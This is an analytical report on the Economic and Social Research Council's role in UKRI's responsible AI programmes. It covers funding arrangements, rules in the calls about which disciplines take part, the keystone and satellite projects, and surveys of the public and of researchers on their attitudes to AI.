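# The Economic and Social Research Council's part in UKRI's responsible AI programmes

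## What is the ESRC, and how does it take part in programmes that other councils lead?

The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) is the United Kingdom's main public funder of social science. It pays for research and doctoral training in fields such as economics, sociology, politics, psychology and management, most of it in universities. Since 2018 it has been one of the seven research councils inside UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public investor in research. UKRI also contains Research England, which funds English universities directly, and Innovate UK, which supports companies. The other councils most relevant to this report are the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), whose field includes computer science, and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC).

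UKRI has backed three large programmes on responsible AI. UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)* uses the term to mean developing and using AI in ways that address ethical concerns and keep the risk of bad consequences low. Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) began in 2020 and dealt with machines that act with little or no human control, such as driverless cars and drones. BRAID followed in 2022, with directors at the University of Edinburgh and roots in the arts and humanities. Responsible AI UK (RAI UK), a consortium under the University of Southampton, started in 2023. EPSRC led TAS and leads RAI UK, and AHRC leads BRAID. ESRC leads none of the three, but it is listed among the funders of calls in TAS and RAI UK. The significance of that listing depends on how UKRI distributes money and makes decisions internally.

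### A small council with a wide remit

The last year with a published whole budget for each council is 2025/26. DSIT (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set ESRC's at £123 million, beside £640 million for EPSRC and £70 million for AHRC. The seven research councils had about £2.7 billion between them, so ESRC's part came to roughly 4.5%. (DSIT set UKRI's budget at the time. The government has since decided to close the department, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026).)

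For 2026/27, UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* puts ESRC at £66 million, EPSRC at £292 million and AHRC at £39 million. These newer figures cover only applicant-led research, meaning grants for which researchers propose their own topics. UKRI no longer divides the rest of its spending by council, and it warns that the new allocations cannot be compared directly with the old ones. The difference between the £66 million and the earlier £123 million therefore does not show that ministers halved ESRC's budget.

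Much of ESRC's money is committed before anyone proposes a new programme. In its plan for 2022 to 2025, ESRC (2022) reported around 2,700 doctoral studentships across 73 universities and more than £50 million a year for data, which covers long-running household surveys, archives and linked government records. It also supports research centres such as the one at the Institute for Fiscal Studies. A grant of £25 million over five years, the amount on offer for Responsible AI UK, is therefore large for ESRC. It comes to £5 million a year, which is about 4% of ESRC's 2025/26 budget and less than 1% of EPSRC's.

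But size cannot be the whole reason ESRC leads none of the three programmes. AHRC is smaller still, and it funds BRAID. The University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures* puts BRAID's cost at £15.9 million over six years, which is also nearly 4% of AHRC's budget each year.

AI is squarely within ESRC's remit. UKRI's *Artificial intelligence in the economy and society* gives three areas that the council supports:

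- how people interact with AI and how it affects them
- how social science guides the development, adoption and diffusion of AI
- how social scientists use AI in their own research

ESRC describes its role as ensuring that "social science guides the development and adoption of AI", so that the benefits grow and the harms are identified and reduced. Guiding AI's development is more ambitious than studying its effects once engineers have built it, and it is hard to do from outside the programmes in which the engineers work. ESRC's own AI-related investments include the Digital Good Network, which studies what a good digital society would look like, and the Digital Futures at Work Research Centre, which studies technology and jobs. Of the three responsible AI programmes, UKRI mentions only Responsible AI UK in its account of ESRC's AI work, along with two social science projects attached to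 it.

### Where the money comes from

Councils can pay for a shared programme from their own budgets, or UKRI can pay from a fund that belongs to no council. Rosemberg, Brown and Yordanova (2026) call the second arrangement neutral funding in *Final Evaluation of the UKRI Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF)*. When councils pool their own budgets, each has a research community to answer to and a reason to watch how much money comes back to it. Councils told the evaluators that neutral funding made them "less proprietorial" and more interested in backing the best opportunities. They were describing their own behaviour, so their account warrants slight caution, but the difference in incentives is real.

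The Strategic Priorities Fund was worth £831 million and supported 34 programmes, including TAS. UKRI decided centrally which programmes to fund, and the councils then designed and ran them under light oversight. TAS grew out of an EPSRC exercise called Big Ideas, and EPSRC managed it, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). So the engineering council proposed the programme and ran it day to day, although the money came from a fund that wasn't tied to any one council.

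Responsible AI UK draws on a later fund, the Technology Missions Fund. UKRI set up this £320 million fund for AI, engineering biology, telecommunications and quantum technologies, to run from 2022/23 to 2024/25, and lists ESRC among its partners. As with the earlier fund, UKRI held it for several councils at once, but in practice it was less neutral between them. UKRI names Kedar Pandya, an executive director of EPSRC, as the fund's Senior Responsible Owner, the official who answers for it. EPSRC supports Responsible AI UK alongside the fund, according to UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*.

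That mixture affected what the grant could pay for. UKRI's call for applications, *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, spread the £25 million over five years. The first two years, worth £10 million, were to build up work across all of UKRI's disciplines. The remaining three, worth £15 million, were to be "primarily for research within EPSRC's remit", and UKRI gave the source of the funding as the reason. The Technology Missions Fund ended in March 2025, when the first two years ran out, so EPSRC's own money most likely took over then. UKRI left open the possibility of widening the remit later.

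### What a lead council decides, and what is left for the others

UKRI gives each shared programme a lead council, which issues the call, applies its own eligibility rules, organises the assessment and manages the grants. A co-funder is any other council named as a funder of the call, whether or not it contributes money from its own budget.

UKRI (2021) named AHRC, EPSRC and ESRC as the funders of a TAS call on responsibility in autonomous systems, with the £3 million coming from the Strategic Priorities Fund. EPSRC led the call, so its standard eligibility rules applied and reviewers used its guidance. This had small practical effects. A senior EPSRC fellowship made a researcher eligible to apply, but someone whose only qualifying post was an ESRC fellowship had to ask EPSRC whether they could. The later call for Responsible AI UK used standard UKRI rules, which listed ESRC and AHRC fellowships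 alongside EPSRC's. EPSRC still appointed the project officer, who deals with the grant holder, and its AI and robotics team was responsible for monitoring the activity.

A co-funder can influence the wording of a call, among other things. The Medical Research Council led a programme on adolescent mental health in which three councils contributed to the calls. Rosemberg and colleagues report that naming all three was key to attracting applicants who would not otherwise have approached a medical funder. A council's name on a call can therefore change who applies, even if the council brings no money.

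ESRC can also take part in assessing applications. For Responsible AI UK, UKRI had the councils involved examine applications internally before the expert panel saw them, and applications outside the call's remit went no further. After the award, ESRC can have influence through the programme's governance. The same call required an independent advisory board that would meet at least every six months and include a UKRI representative. UKRI chooses that person, and the call does not reserve the seat for ESRC.

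ESRC's part in consultation before the call is harder to trace. In its equality assessment of the Responsible AI UK call, UKRI (2022) listed the groups it had consulted, including its own AI Steering Group, EPSRC's advisory groups and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. ESRC may well have been represented on the steering group, but none of its own committees is on the list.

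"Partner" is a broader term than "co-funder". UKRI uses it for any organisation that takes part in an area of work. The BBC, for example, is a partner in BRAID. The term does not indicate who pays or who makes decisions.

### Why Responsible AI UK has more than one price

The full economic cost of a British research project is its whole cost to the university, including overheads. UKRI usually pays 80% of that, and under its *Costs you can apply for* the university has to find the rest. The same project can therefore appear to cost more or less depending on who describes it.

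If the £25 million on offer for Responsible AI UK is 80% of the cost, the whole cost is £31.25 million (£25 million divided by 0.8), and the universities must find the remaining £6.25 million. This is why the University of Cambridge's *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), a notice to its researchers about the call, lists both a total budget of £31.2 million and an award of up to £25 million.

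The same calculation may explain the £31 million that UKRI announced with the award in *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*, and the more exact £30.7 million in its *Artificial intelligence and robotics theme*. Alternatively, the £31 million may be UKRI's own payment, since the call included a possible extra £5 million, which would have raised that payment to £30 million and the full economic cost to £37.5 million. UKRI describes the £31 million as money awarded, which fits either explanation. In 2024 it committed a further £4 million, which would bring the total to the £35 million that RAI UK now gives. Comparisons of programmes by size are affected by this uncertainty, because UKRI may pay a fifth less than a project costs.

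### A call that ESRC did run

ESRC has also been the coordinating agency for a joint call, according to *Canada-UK Artificial Intelligence Initiative* from SSHRC, the Canadian funder of social sciences and humanities. In June 2019, ESRC joined AHRC, EPSRC, the Medical Research Council and Canada's three federal research funders in calling for projects on responsible AI. The funders offered up to £8.2 million in total. Applications went through ESRC's system, and its website held the call documents. A British team could ask for up to £625,000 at full economic cost, of which UKRI would usually pay 80%, or £500,000.

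Each project needed one lead investigator in each country. *The Canada-UK Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2019), ESRC's slides for applicants, required the two leads to come from different domains out of three: social sciences and humanities, health and biomedical sciences, and natural sciences and engineering. A computer scientist and a medical researcher could therefore lead a project together. Even with ESRC in charge, neither lead had to be a social scientist, although the call did aim for research designs that considered matters such as gender and socio-economic status.

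The procedure gave the other funders a more visible place than they had in the two EPSRC-led calls. After peer review and a chance for applicants to reply, a panel met to assess the proposals. A funders' forum followed the same week, before the results were announced. Neither the 2021 TAS call nor the Responsible AI UK call describes such a forum. When the results were announced in February 2020, Jennifer Rubin, then ESRC's executive chair, spoke of the "inclusive, responsible and impactful development of AI technologies" in the Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom collaborate on responsible artificial intelligence* (2020).

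### ESRC's standing in the three programmes

UKRI is now changing the arrangement under which all these calls took place. TAS, Responsible AI UK and BRAID all date from the older system, in which one council led and others put their names to the call. UKRI's *2026 budget allocations* provides, from April 2026, for a single programme across the whole organisation in fields such as AI where several councils have a significant interest. According to UKRI's AI strategy, the Senior Responsible Owner of the AI programme is Charlotte Deane, EPSRC's executive chair.

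| Programme | Lead council | Dates | Total money | Source of money | ESRC's formal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | EPSRC | From 2020; grants from the 2021 responsibility call were due to end in mid-2024 | £33.7 million | Strategic Priorities Fund | Co-funder: a named funder of the 2021 call |
| Responsible AI UK | EPSRC | May 2023 to March 2028, as set in the call | About £31 million at the award; £35 million in later statements | Technology Missions Fund and EPSRC | Co-funder: a named funder of the call, but not a named source of the award |
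| BRAID | AHRC | October 2022 to May 2029 | £15.9 million | AHRC | None: not a listed partner, though the programme's aims include social science |

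## How was social science built into Trustworthy Autonomous Systems and Responsible AI UK?

TAS and RAI UK each have a large central team with research projects around it. Social scientists could join the central team or the projects, and UKRI's rules on including them grew firmer over time. But UKRI's calls from 2021 onwards never specifically required a social scientist, and a lawyer or philosopher could usually take the place of a sociologist or economist.

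### The hub and its nodes

Part of the £33 million for TAS went to its hub, a team at the University of Southampton with partners at King's College London and the University of Nottingham. The hub received £11.7 million, according to King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub*, including £4 million for pump-priming projects, which are small grants meant to get new research started.

Most of the remaining money paid for research nodes, each of them a team working on one quality that a trustworthy machine needs. EPSRC advertised for seven nodes in December 2019. It offered up to £20.5 million, or about £3 million each over 42 months, as the University of Cambridge's *Trustworthy autonomous systems* (2019) told researchers there. In 2020 UKRI announced six:

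- functionality, at Bristol
- governance and regulation, at Edinburgh
- resilience, at York
- trust, at Heriot-Watt
- verifiability, at Leicester
- security, at Lancaster

According to MyResearchConnect's *UKRI Funding Available for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Research Nodes*, EPSRC told applicants that society would need "fully integrated advances" in technical research and in the social sciences and humanities before it could trust autonomous systems. The University of Southampton promised similar integration when it announced the hub. However, computer scientists and engineers from EPSRC's fields led the nodes, even where the subject was partly ESRC's. Subramanian Ramamoorthy, a roboticist, led the work on governance and regulation, and Helen Hastie, a computer scientist, led the work on trust. Social scientists could join as co-investigators.

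### The 2021 call on responsibility

In the 2021 call, which named ESRC as a funder, UKRI offered the £3 million as up to four grants of £400,000 to £700,000, each lasting 30 months from January 2022. The total is roughly what one node cost, so UKRI may have been using money meant for the seventh node, which it had planned but not launched. UKRI drew up the call after consulting a range of interested groups and then took advice from the programme's Strategic Advisory Board, according to its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2021).

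The subject was responsibility for machines that act on their own. UKRI wanted research on how to design them so that people can trace who answers for their decisions and failures. It hoped to hear from twelve disciplines, of which only computer science and engineering were technical. The others included sociology, politics, psychology, organisational management, innovation studies, international studies, law and philosophy. Projects were to integrate researchers from different disciplines, "particularly from social sciences, arts and humanities". One suggested topic, what individuals and societies think about responsibility for autonomous systems, would be hard to study without social science.

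Under the marking scheme, reviewers were to give most weight to the quality of the research and its fit to the call. Fit included the potential for cross-disciplinary work, so a proposal had to cross disciplines to do well. But the integration of those disciplines carried less weight. It came under "resources and management", in the lowest of three tiers, alongside the plan for handling risks, and UKRI asked for it only "as appropriate".

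UKRI also restricted the kind of social science that would fit. It asked for new design methods, models and techniques specific to autonomous systems rather than general work on responsible research and innovation (RRI), and applicants had to show that they understood the difference. RRI, a tradition in which many social scientists who study technology work, asks researchers to think ahead about the consequences of their work and involve the people it may affect. A sociologist would have struggled to make a case for observing how engineers behave, but would have had a good case for helping them design a more accountable machine. This was close to ESRC's own ambition to guide AI's development, but it left the engineers' project at the centre.

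After that, applications followed EPSRC's procedures. Applicants had to select EPSRC as the council on the online form, and its AI and robotics team answered their questions. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in writing, and an interview panel then ranked those that passed this stage. UKRI made no promise about which disciplines the panel would include. Once a project was running, EPSRC could review it at any time, and the team could lose some or all of its remaining funding if the review went badly.

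### Making Systems Answer

Making Systems Answer, at the University of Edinburgh, was one of the funded projects. Its grant was just over £559,000, according to the university's *Project to build trust in autonomous machines*. The philosopher Shannon Vallor led the project with Tillmann Vierkant from her school, Michael Rovatsos and Nadin Kokciyan from informatics, and Nayha Sethi from the university's Centre for Biomedicine, Self and Society.

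Their subject was what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where someone ought to be responsible for a decision but nobody is. For example, a bank's software might turn down a loan without anyone at the bank being able to explain why. Blaming the software makes little sense, because it cannot bear responsibility. The staff who used it may have had no real control over the decision, and the programmers may never have foreseen the case.

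The team set out to narrow such gaps by making systems more answerable to the people who rely on them. The term for this in the project's full title is "dialogical design", meaning design built around dialogue. The researchers planned to write guidance for people who work with autonomous systems in workplaces, healthcare and finance. Their partners were the Scottish Government's Digital Directorate, the NHS AI Lab and the software company SAS.

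Vallor described the work as a mixture of philosophical, legal and computational approaches. This was the integration UKRI had asked for, but AHRC covers philosophy and shares law with ESRC. Sethi's centre, which studies medicine in its social setting, was probably the closest to ESRC's own field. One project out of a possible four is little evidence about the others, but it shows that a team could meet the rule on disciplines with hardly any of the social science that ESRC mainly funds.

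### What the hub did with its own money

The hub took over UKRI's wording for its pump-priming grants. In August 2021 it offered eight to ten awards of £50,000 to £150,000 for year-long projects, and it too asked for researchers "particularly from social sciences, arts and humanities", according to Horizon's *TAS Hub Pump priming programme* (2021). (Horizon is a digital economy research institute at Nottingham.)

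Some of the hub's later projects studied people more than machines. In April 2023 it commissioned a group of studies to prepare for RAI UK. One of these, REGALS, examined whether members of the public would use legal advice from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, and whether they would act on it when little was at stake. In another, the team built a small robot that nodded and blinked as it listened, and tested whether these gestures led people to trust it too much or tell it too much. RAI UK's *Vision to Reality* (2024), the programme's first annual report, describes both.

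The hub also helped to produce a deck of cards that research teams can use to work through the possible consequences of their projects. The cards follow the four steps of an RRI framework: anticipate, reflect, engage and act. UKRI had ruled out RRI as the main subject of its responsibility grants, but the cards brought it into the programme as a working method.

RAI UK looked back on TAS and similar programmes abroad in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It concluded that combining legal, social and technical expertise "needs deliberate facilitation and governance structures to be effective". Researchers from different fields also have to develop a shared vocabulary and be willing to work outside their comfort zones.

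### The call for Responsible AI UK

UKRI cited disconnected work as a reason for its next programme. The call, from EPSRC, AHRC, ESRC and Innovate UK, closed in February 2023. UKRI wrote that the three research councils were already funding research on the technologies behind responsible AI, but in a "piecemeal approach", a criticism that supported making a single large award. It wanted one leadership team to connect this work and to study the technology together with its social and economic setting.

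UKRI changed how it chose the winner. There were no written reviews from outside experts this time. The councils' internal check gave ESRC a part in the process that UKRI had not described in 2021. A panel then assessed the applications, and UKRI stated that it would be interdisciplinary. Breadth also counted for more. Engagement with problems that cross technological, "sociotechnical" and humanities disciplines now came under fit to the call, one of the two primary criteria. (Sociotechnical research studies a technology together with the people and organisations around it.)

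UKRI wanted leaders from a diverse range of disciplines who could unite technical, social and humanities researchers, but an applicant could read its call as asking for technical leaders with social scientists around them. The only fields named in its list of the expertise that the team should have were science and engineering. Social scientists were mentioned elsewhere, among the people whom the programme should bring together. There was plenty for them to do, since the plans had to cover regulation, the spread of AI through the economy and its adoption by businesses.

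The choice of leaders mattered because they would give out much of the money. UKRI suggested dividing the grant into three roughly equal parts: one for the leadership team and its own research, one for further research led by the consortium, and one for competitions open to others. Once the councils had awarded the grant, RAI UK would therefore make many of the decisions about which disciplines to fund.

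UKRI set the budget year by year:

| Financial year | UKRI's payment | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | £4 million | Work across UKRI's whole remit |
| 2024/25 | £6 million | Work across UKRI's whole remit |
| 2025/26 | £5 million | Primarily research within EPSRC's remit |
| 2026/27 | £5 million | Primarily research within EPSRC's remit |
| 2027/28 | £5 million | Primarily research within EPSRC's remit |

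These sums are UKRI's 80% share of the full economic cost. RAI UK could not move money between the first two years, so it had to spend the £10 million for all disciplines while it was still hiring staff and setting itself up. Social scientists who needed longer to find partners in computer science would be looking for money just as the remit narrowed.

### The social scientists in charge

Southampton, which had led the TAS hub, also led the winning team. Sarvapali Ramchurn, the computer scientist who directed the hub, became chief executive. The chief operating officer and the chair of the executive team are also professors of computing.

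RAI UK's most senior social scientist is Gina Neff, its deputy chief executive, who studies the social effects of technology at the University of Cambridge. She is also an associate director of the ESRC-funded Digital Good Network, so she connects the programme to ESRC's own investments. When RAI UK launched, the University of Cambridge announced that she would direct the programme's strategy group. The post carried some influence because RAI UK consulted the group when choosing the themes for its largest projects.

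RAI UK divides its work into "pillars", such as skills and research. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, became deputy chair of the pillar that connects RAI UK with other programmes. He also leads a working group on public dialogue. Caitlin Bentley, who works on AI education and critical theory at King's College London, became deputy chair for skills. Elvira Perez Vallejos of Nottingham, whose work covers mental health technology, RRI and public involvement, chairs the pillar on equality and inclusion.

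Whether all of these people count as social scientists depends on how broadly the field is defined. By any definition, social science was clearly represented among the 16 people RAI UK listed as its leaders in 2024, but mostly by deputies. Neff, Stilgoe and Bentley all held deputy posts, while a specialist in human-computer interaction chaired research and a specialist in formal methods, a branch of computer science, chaired skills.

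### The three keystone projects

RAI UK opened the competition for its keystone projects in November 2023, after town hall meetings in London, Belfast, Cardiff and Glasgow and 22 roundtables. The competition had the firmest rule on disciplines in either programme. According to UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects*, RAI UK would refuse any application without "a mix of technical and non-technical disciplines engaged in joint activities". Adding a sociologist to write a separate chapter would not have been enough. However, the rule did not specifically require social science, because law and ethics also counted as non-technical disciplines.

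RAI UK's leaders and some outsiders made the first selection. The final panel included members of RAI UK, outside experts and representatives of UKRI, with no seat set aside for ESRC. The budget was up to £10 million for three to five projects, and UKRI announced three, worth £10.5 million in total.

PROBabLE Futures, led by Marion Oswald of Northumbria Law School, has £3.4 million over four years, according to Northumbria University's *Major funding for flagship research project on AI in Law Enforcement* (2024). It studies AI that produces probabilities, such as a facial recognition system that reports a likely match between two faces. The police may understand that the match is uncertain, but a prosecutor or judge who sees it later may not. The researchers study how such results move from policing through the courts to probation, and how well safeguards such as independent scrutiny panels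 work. They are also gathering mock trial studies from around the world to see how uncertain AI evidence affects a case. The team has since held a mock trial of its own, judging by the title of Northumbria University's *PROBabLE Futures Holds Its First Mock Trial Exploring AI-Generated Evidence*. Social research is more central to this project than to the other two keystones, because its main question is how people and institutions use a machine's output.

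AdSoLve, a project on the weaknesses of LLMs in medicine and law, is more technical. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, leads it. The project's main product is a set of tests for judging LLMs. Its social side consists of working with the people who will use the tests and adding RRI criteria to the technical ones. RAI UK's *AdSoLve* lists Rob Procter, who works on social informatics, and the philosopher Tom Sorell among the team. The programme's second annual report, RAI UK (2025), credits a trial in three NHS trusts with a 15% fall in identified demographic bias in diagnostic tools and a 20% rise in clinicians' confidence in AI output, which is an improvement only if the tools are reliable. The report gives no sample size and does not explain how the team measured either change, so the figures are hard to judge.

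The third keystone, Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), takes its social science from participatory research, in which people affected by a system help to study it. Simone Stumpf at the University of Glasgow leads 31 researchers at seven universities. They are building tools that let people with no background in AI audit a system, or check it for harm. The team held three-hour workshops with 17 patients, teachers and parents, and worked with 96 professionals from museums and elsewhere in cultural heritage. Both groups preferred the word "event" to "harm", because an audit should record good outcomes as well as bad ones. The team had released a first version of its tools by October 2025.

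None of the three keystone projects is mainly about jobs, businesses or the economy, although "responsible AI-powered organisations and economies" was one of the competition's three themes. UKRI funded research on AI and productivity separately, through one of the two satellite projects. The rule on mixed teams brought a good deal of law, ethics and participatory research into the keystones, but less of the economics and management research that ESRC also funds.

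### Did the year-two review widen the remit?

In the original call, UKRI planned to review the grant in its second year and agree on the activities for the last three years. Any widening of the remit would depend on later funding settlements. Neither UKRI nor RAI UK appears to have published the review's outcome, and RAI UK does not mention the review in its 2025 report.

In July 2025 Bashar Nuseibeh, a professor of computing at the Open University, took over as RAI UK's chair of research. He promised more work on dependable AI engineering, deployment and sustainability, which would suit a programme that now depends mainly on EPSRC. But he also spoke of building on its strengths in policy and public engagement. Projects about people continued too. In one, Liz Dowthwaite and colleagues at Nottingham collected views on AI from 36 artists and other creative workers, with an exhibition planned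 for autumn 2025.

Such projects could have fitted the remit without UKRI widening it. The word "primarily" in the call's budget left some room from the start, and EPSRC funds human-computer interaction, where researchers routinely interview and observe people. A social scientist working with computer scientists could still qualify, though one proposing a study of AI and wages would find it harder. The keystone projects are less exposed to the change because RAI UK chose them in its first year, when money was open to every discipline, and they run until 2028. Their social scientists should therefore have funding for most of the EPSRC years, whatever the review decided.

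## What did the social science projects produce, and where does BRAID come in?

UKRI also funded two satellite projects that were mainly social science, which had been only one part of the keystone projects. It announced them alongside the keystones in May 2024, and both ran from April 2024 to March 2025. Public Voices in AI studied what people think of AI and how they can help to shape it. Responsible and Trustworthy AI: Economic Landscape Analysis covered businesses and productivity, which the keystones had largely left out. Both projects appear in UKRI's account of ESRC's AI work.

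### Public Voices in AI

Helen Kennedy, professor of digital society at the University of Sheffield, led Public Voices in AI. She directs the ESRC-funded Digital Good Network, whose associate director, Ros Williams, supported her on the project. Their partners were the Alan Turing Institute, University College London (UCL), the research company Elgon Social Research and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society.

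The team had good connections inside RAI UK. RAI UK's *Meet the Team* lists Kennedy, Jack Stilgoe of UCL and Mhairi Aitken of the Turing Institute as members of the working group on public dialogue that Stilgoe chairs.

Six members of the public advised the researchers throughout the year. All had taken part in earlier public discussions of AI, according to *Public Voices in AI*, an account by Connected by Data, which ran the panel. They commented on the survey topics, pointed out communities that the planned research would miss, and met DSIT officials in November 2024 to discuss early designs for the government's digital services.

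### The survey of the public

The Ada Lovelace and Turing institutes surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024, and the Ada Lovelace Institute published the results in *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). The sample came from a standing panel that the National Centre for Social Research had recruited at random, and 62% of those invited took part. The researchers invited extra Black and Asian people, and extra people with low incomes or few digital skills, because surveys often miss these groups. They then weighted the answers to match the UK population.

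Many polls ask about AI as if it were a single thing. This one asked about eight uses of it, and opinions differed widely between them:

| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Thought it beneficial | Were concerned about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | 91% | 39% |
| Driverless cars | 93% | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% | 63% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% | 47% | 59% |

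The researchers asked about benefit and concern separately, so a person could report both. Fewer than one in five people had heard of AI in welfare decisions, although it was already in use and could affect people with little money to fall back on.

Some 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 39% of the whole public. The researchers had wanted at least 380 Black respondents, but the panel had only 353 Black members, so they invited all of them and 198 replied. With a group that size, the 57% could be wrong by about seven points in either direction, which would still leave it well above the figure for the whole public.

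The institutes had run a similar survey in 2022/23. Since then, concern about AI in welfare decisions had risen from 44% to 59%, and the share of people who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI had risen from 62% to 72%. The two surveys questioned different people, and the first left out Northern Ireland, so the Ada Lovelace Institute treats the changes as signs, not proof, of a trend. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on the survey, have since reported on how political views affect attitudes to AI.

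### The survey of AI researchers

UCL's part of the project was to put similar questions to people who work on AI. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) took names from papers posted online since 2020 and emailed 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024. Their response rate of 7.6% matches the number of people who started the survey, and the 4,260 replies they analysed come to about 4% of those invited. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 81% were men. People with strong views on the social side of AI may also have been more likely to answer.

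The researchers were much more hopeful than the public. Some 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, against 57% in a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Fewer than 1% thought that AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But when picking possible harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

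The UCL team also asked respondents to name their biggest worry about AI. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3.4% gave an answer that the team classed as existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention such risks receive.

The question gives limited support for that conclusion. Someone who gave "misuse" as their greatest worry may also have been very worried about extinction, but had no way to say so in the survey. The team also put closely related answers in other categories, such as "alignment and control" (4.0%), which covers the fear that AI will not act as people intend. The replies date from the summer of 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since then. The result is good evidence that researchers had many different worries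 at that time, but weaker evidence of how seriously they took each one.

Some of the other findings bear directly on ESRC's aim of guiding how AI develops. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), reported that AI researchers wanted the technology to reflect human values but did not pay attention to social science research. They also wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning as a technology comes into use, after others have decided what to build. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the effects, a responsibility that social science research might help them exercise.

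### Who gets asked about AI

Susan Oman, who studies data and inequality at Sheffield, and Sara Cannizzaro reviewed research on public attitudes to AI. For each of 320 pieces of evidence, they recorded who did the research, why, and who took part. Oman reports in *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* that researchers who were positive about AI tended to find that the public was too, while critics tended to find that the public was worried.

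She also describes "inclusion washing", in which researchers approach a particular group to give an impression of acceptance. In her example, a study found that Black women supported using AI to diagnose breast cancer. The researchers had questioned only Black women, and had worded the questions in a way that made this result likely. A health service that relied on the finding might buy a system believing that these women supported it.

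In other studies, researchers recruited a diverse sample but never compared the groups within it. *Re-viewing evidence as call to action*, by Oman and Cannizzaro, also gives cases where researchers played down people's concerns when writing up their results, for instance by stressing that AI worried people less than online crime did.

Oman gives no figures for how often any of this happened, so it is hard to tell whether she is describing a general pattern or some bad examples. Her argument also applies to Public Voices, whose researchers started from the belief that listening to people improves AI. They did at least publish the questions, data and analysis code for their public survey, so others can check that work.

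### Community projects and a framework

Public Voices set aside up to £195,000, roughly a quarter of its budget, for projects with people whom AI harms or whom AI research overlooks. Surveys can record people's opinions but give them little say in what happens next. Applicants had three weeks in the summer of 2024 to apply, a short time for a small charity. The money went to four projects, according to RAI UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Those involved included the Workers' Observatory and the Migrants' Rights Network, with asylum seekers and people who find work through apps among the participants.

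Researchers from local communities also carried out studies in Belfast, Southampton and Lambeth. In its report on people's views of AI and the public good, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) found low confidence in the direction of AI policy and a strong wish for policy made with the public's consent.

The project's most practical product is a framework, with a workbook, that Reema Patel of Elgon Social Research wrote for organisations that want to involve people in AI. RAI UK's *Public Voices in AI* describes the framework as arranging ways of involving people along a spectrum from low power to high power. It draws on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which ranks forms of involvement by how much control citizens gain. For example, asking people to comment on a finished product would fall near the low-power end, and letting them decide whether to build a product would fall near the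 high-power end. An organisation can use the workbook to judge where its plans fall. The team also published a collection of past projects involving the public.

Oman has continued the work in a pilot called Let's Talk AI, which tells people's stories about AI in comics designed for phones. EPSRC is funding the pilot through an AI skills award, according to the University of Sheffield's *Let's Talk AI launches*.

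### The economic landscape project

Diane Coyle, an economist and professor of public policy at Cambridge, led the second satellite, which had a budget of £650,000. She worked with colleagues at Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy, The Productivity Institute in Manchester and the Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence at King's College London. ESRC funds The Productivity Institute, so both satellites drew on organisations that ESRC already supported.

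Coyle's team asked how responsible AI could raise productivity, and how economic considerations should affect the way people develop it. RAI UK breaks this down into more concrete questions, including who gains from AI and who bears the costs, and which incentives, business models and regulations would lead companies to use AI responsibly. A company may have little reason to pay for careful testing, for instance, if the benefits go mainly to other people.

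The plan was to combine a broad survey of the field with a few detailed examples. The team presented its work in Manchester on 20 March 2025, and the titles of the five talks, listed in RAI UK's *Responsible and Trustworthy AI*, give an idea of the methods:

- a systematic look at research on the economics of AI
- a synthesis of existing studies on AI adoption and productivity in different sectors
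- a scan of British AI businesses
- an analysis of why companies decide to adopt AI
- a case study of productivity in social care

The results are much harder to find. Apart from the talks, RAI UK lists only an opinion piece arguing that AI can raise productivity in public services. It gives no figures for how much AI raises productivity or how many companies have adopted it. RAI UK's 2025 report gives Public Voices its own case study but covers the economic project in part of one sentence. Coyle's team may have published its findings as academic papers under other names, but RAI UK has not presented them to the policymakers and businesses the project was meant to help.

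The Productivity Institute's *Responsible and Trustworthy AI* describes the analysis as "a preliminary step" that would help set priorities before anyone committed more money to these questions. But the project ended on 31 March 2025, just as RAI UK's budget was due to narrow towards EPSRC's remit, leaving the programme less able to fund a next step.

### Who paid for the satellites

UKRI put an extra £4 million into RAI UK in 2024. The money came through the Technology Missions Fund and was for the keystones and the satellites, according to the University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024). UKRI gave £750,000 for Public Voices and £650,000 for the economic project, but did not say how it would divide the other £2.6 million.

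Two larger figures for the Public Voices budget have since appeared. The University of Sheffield's *Public Voices in AI* puts UKRI's investment at £850,000, and the university later called Public Voices a £1 million project. If the £850,000 was UKRI's usual 80% share of the full economic cost, that cost would have been just over £1 million, which would explain the higher figure. The rise from £750,000 may reflect money from another funder, but nobody has published a breakdown.

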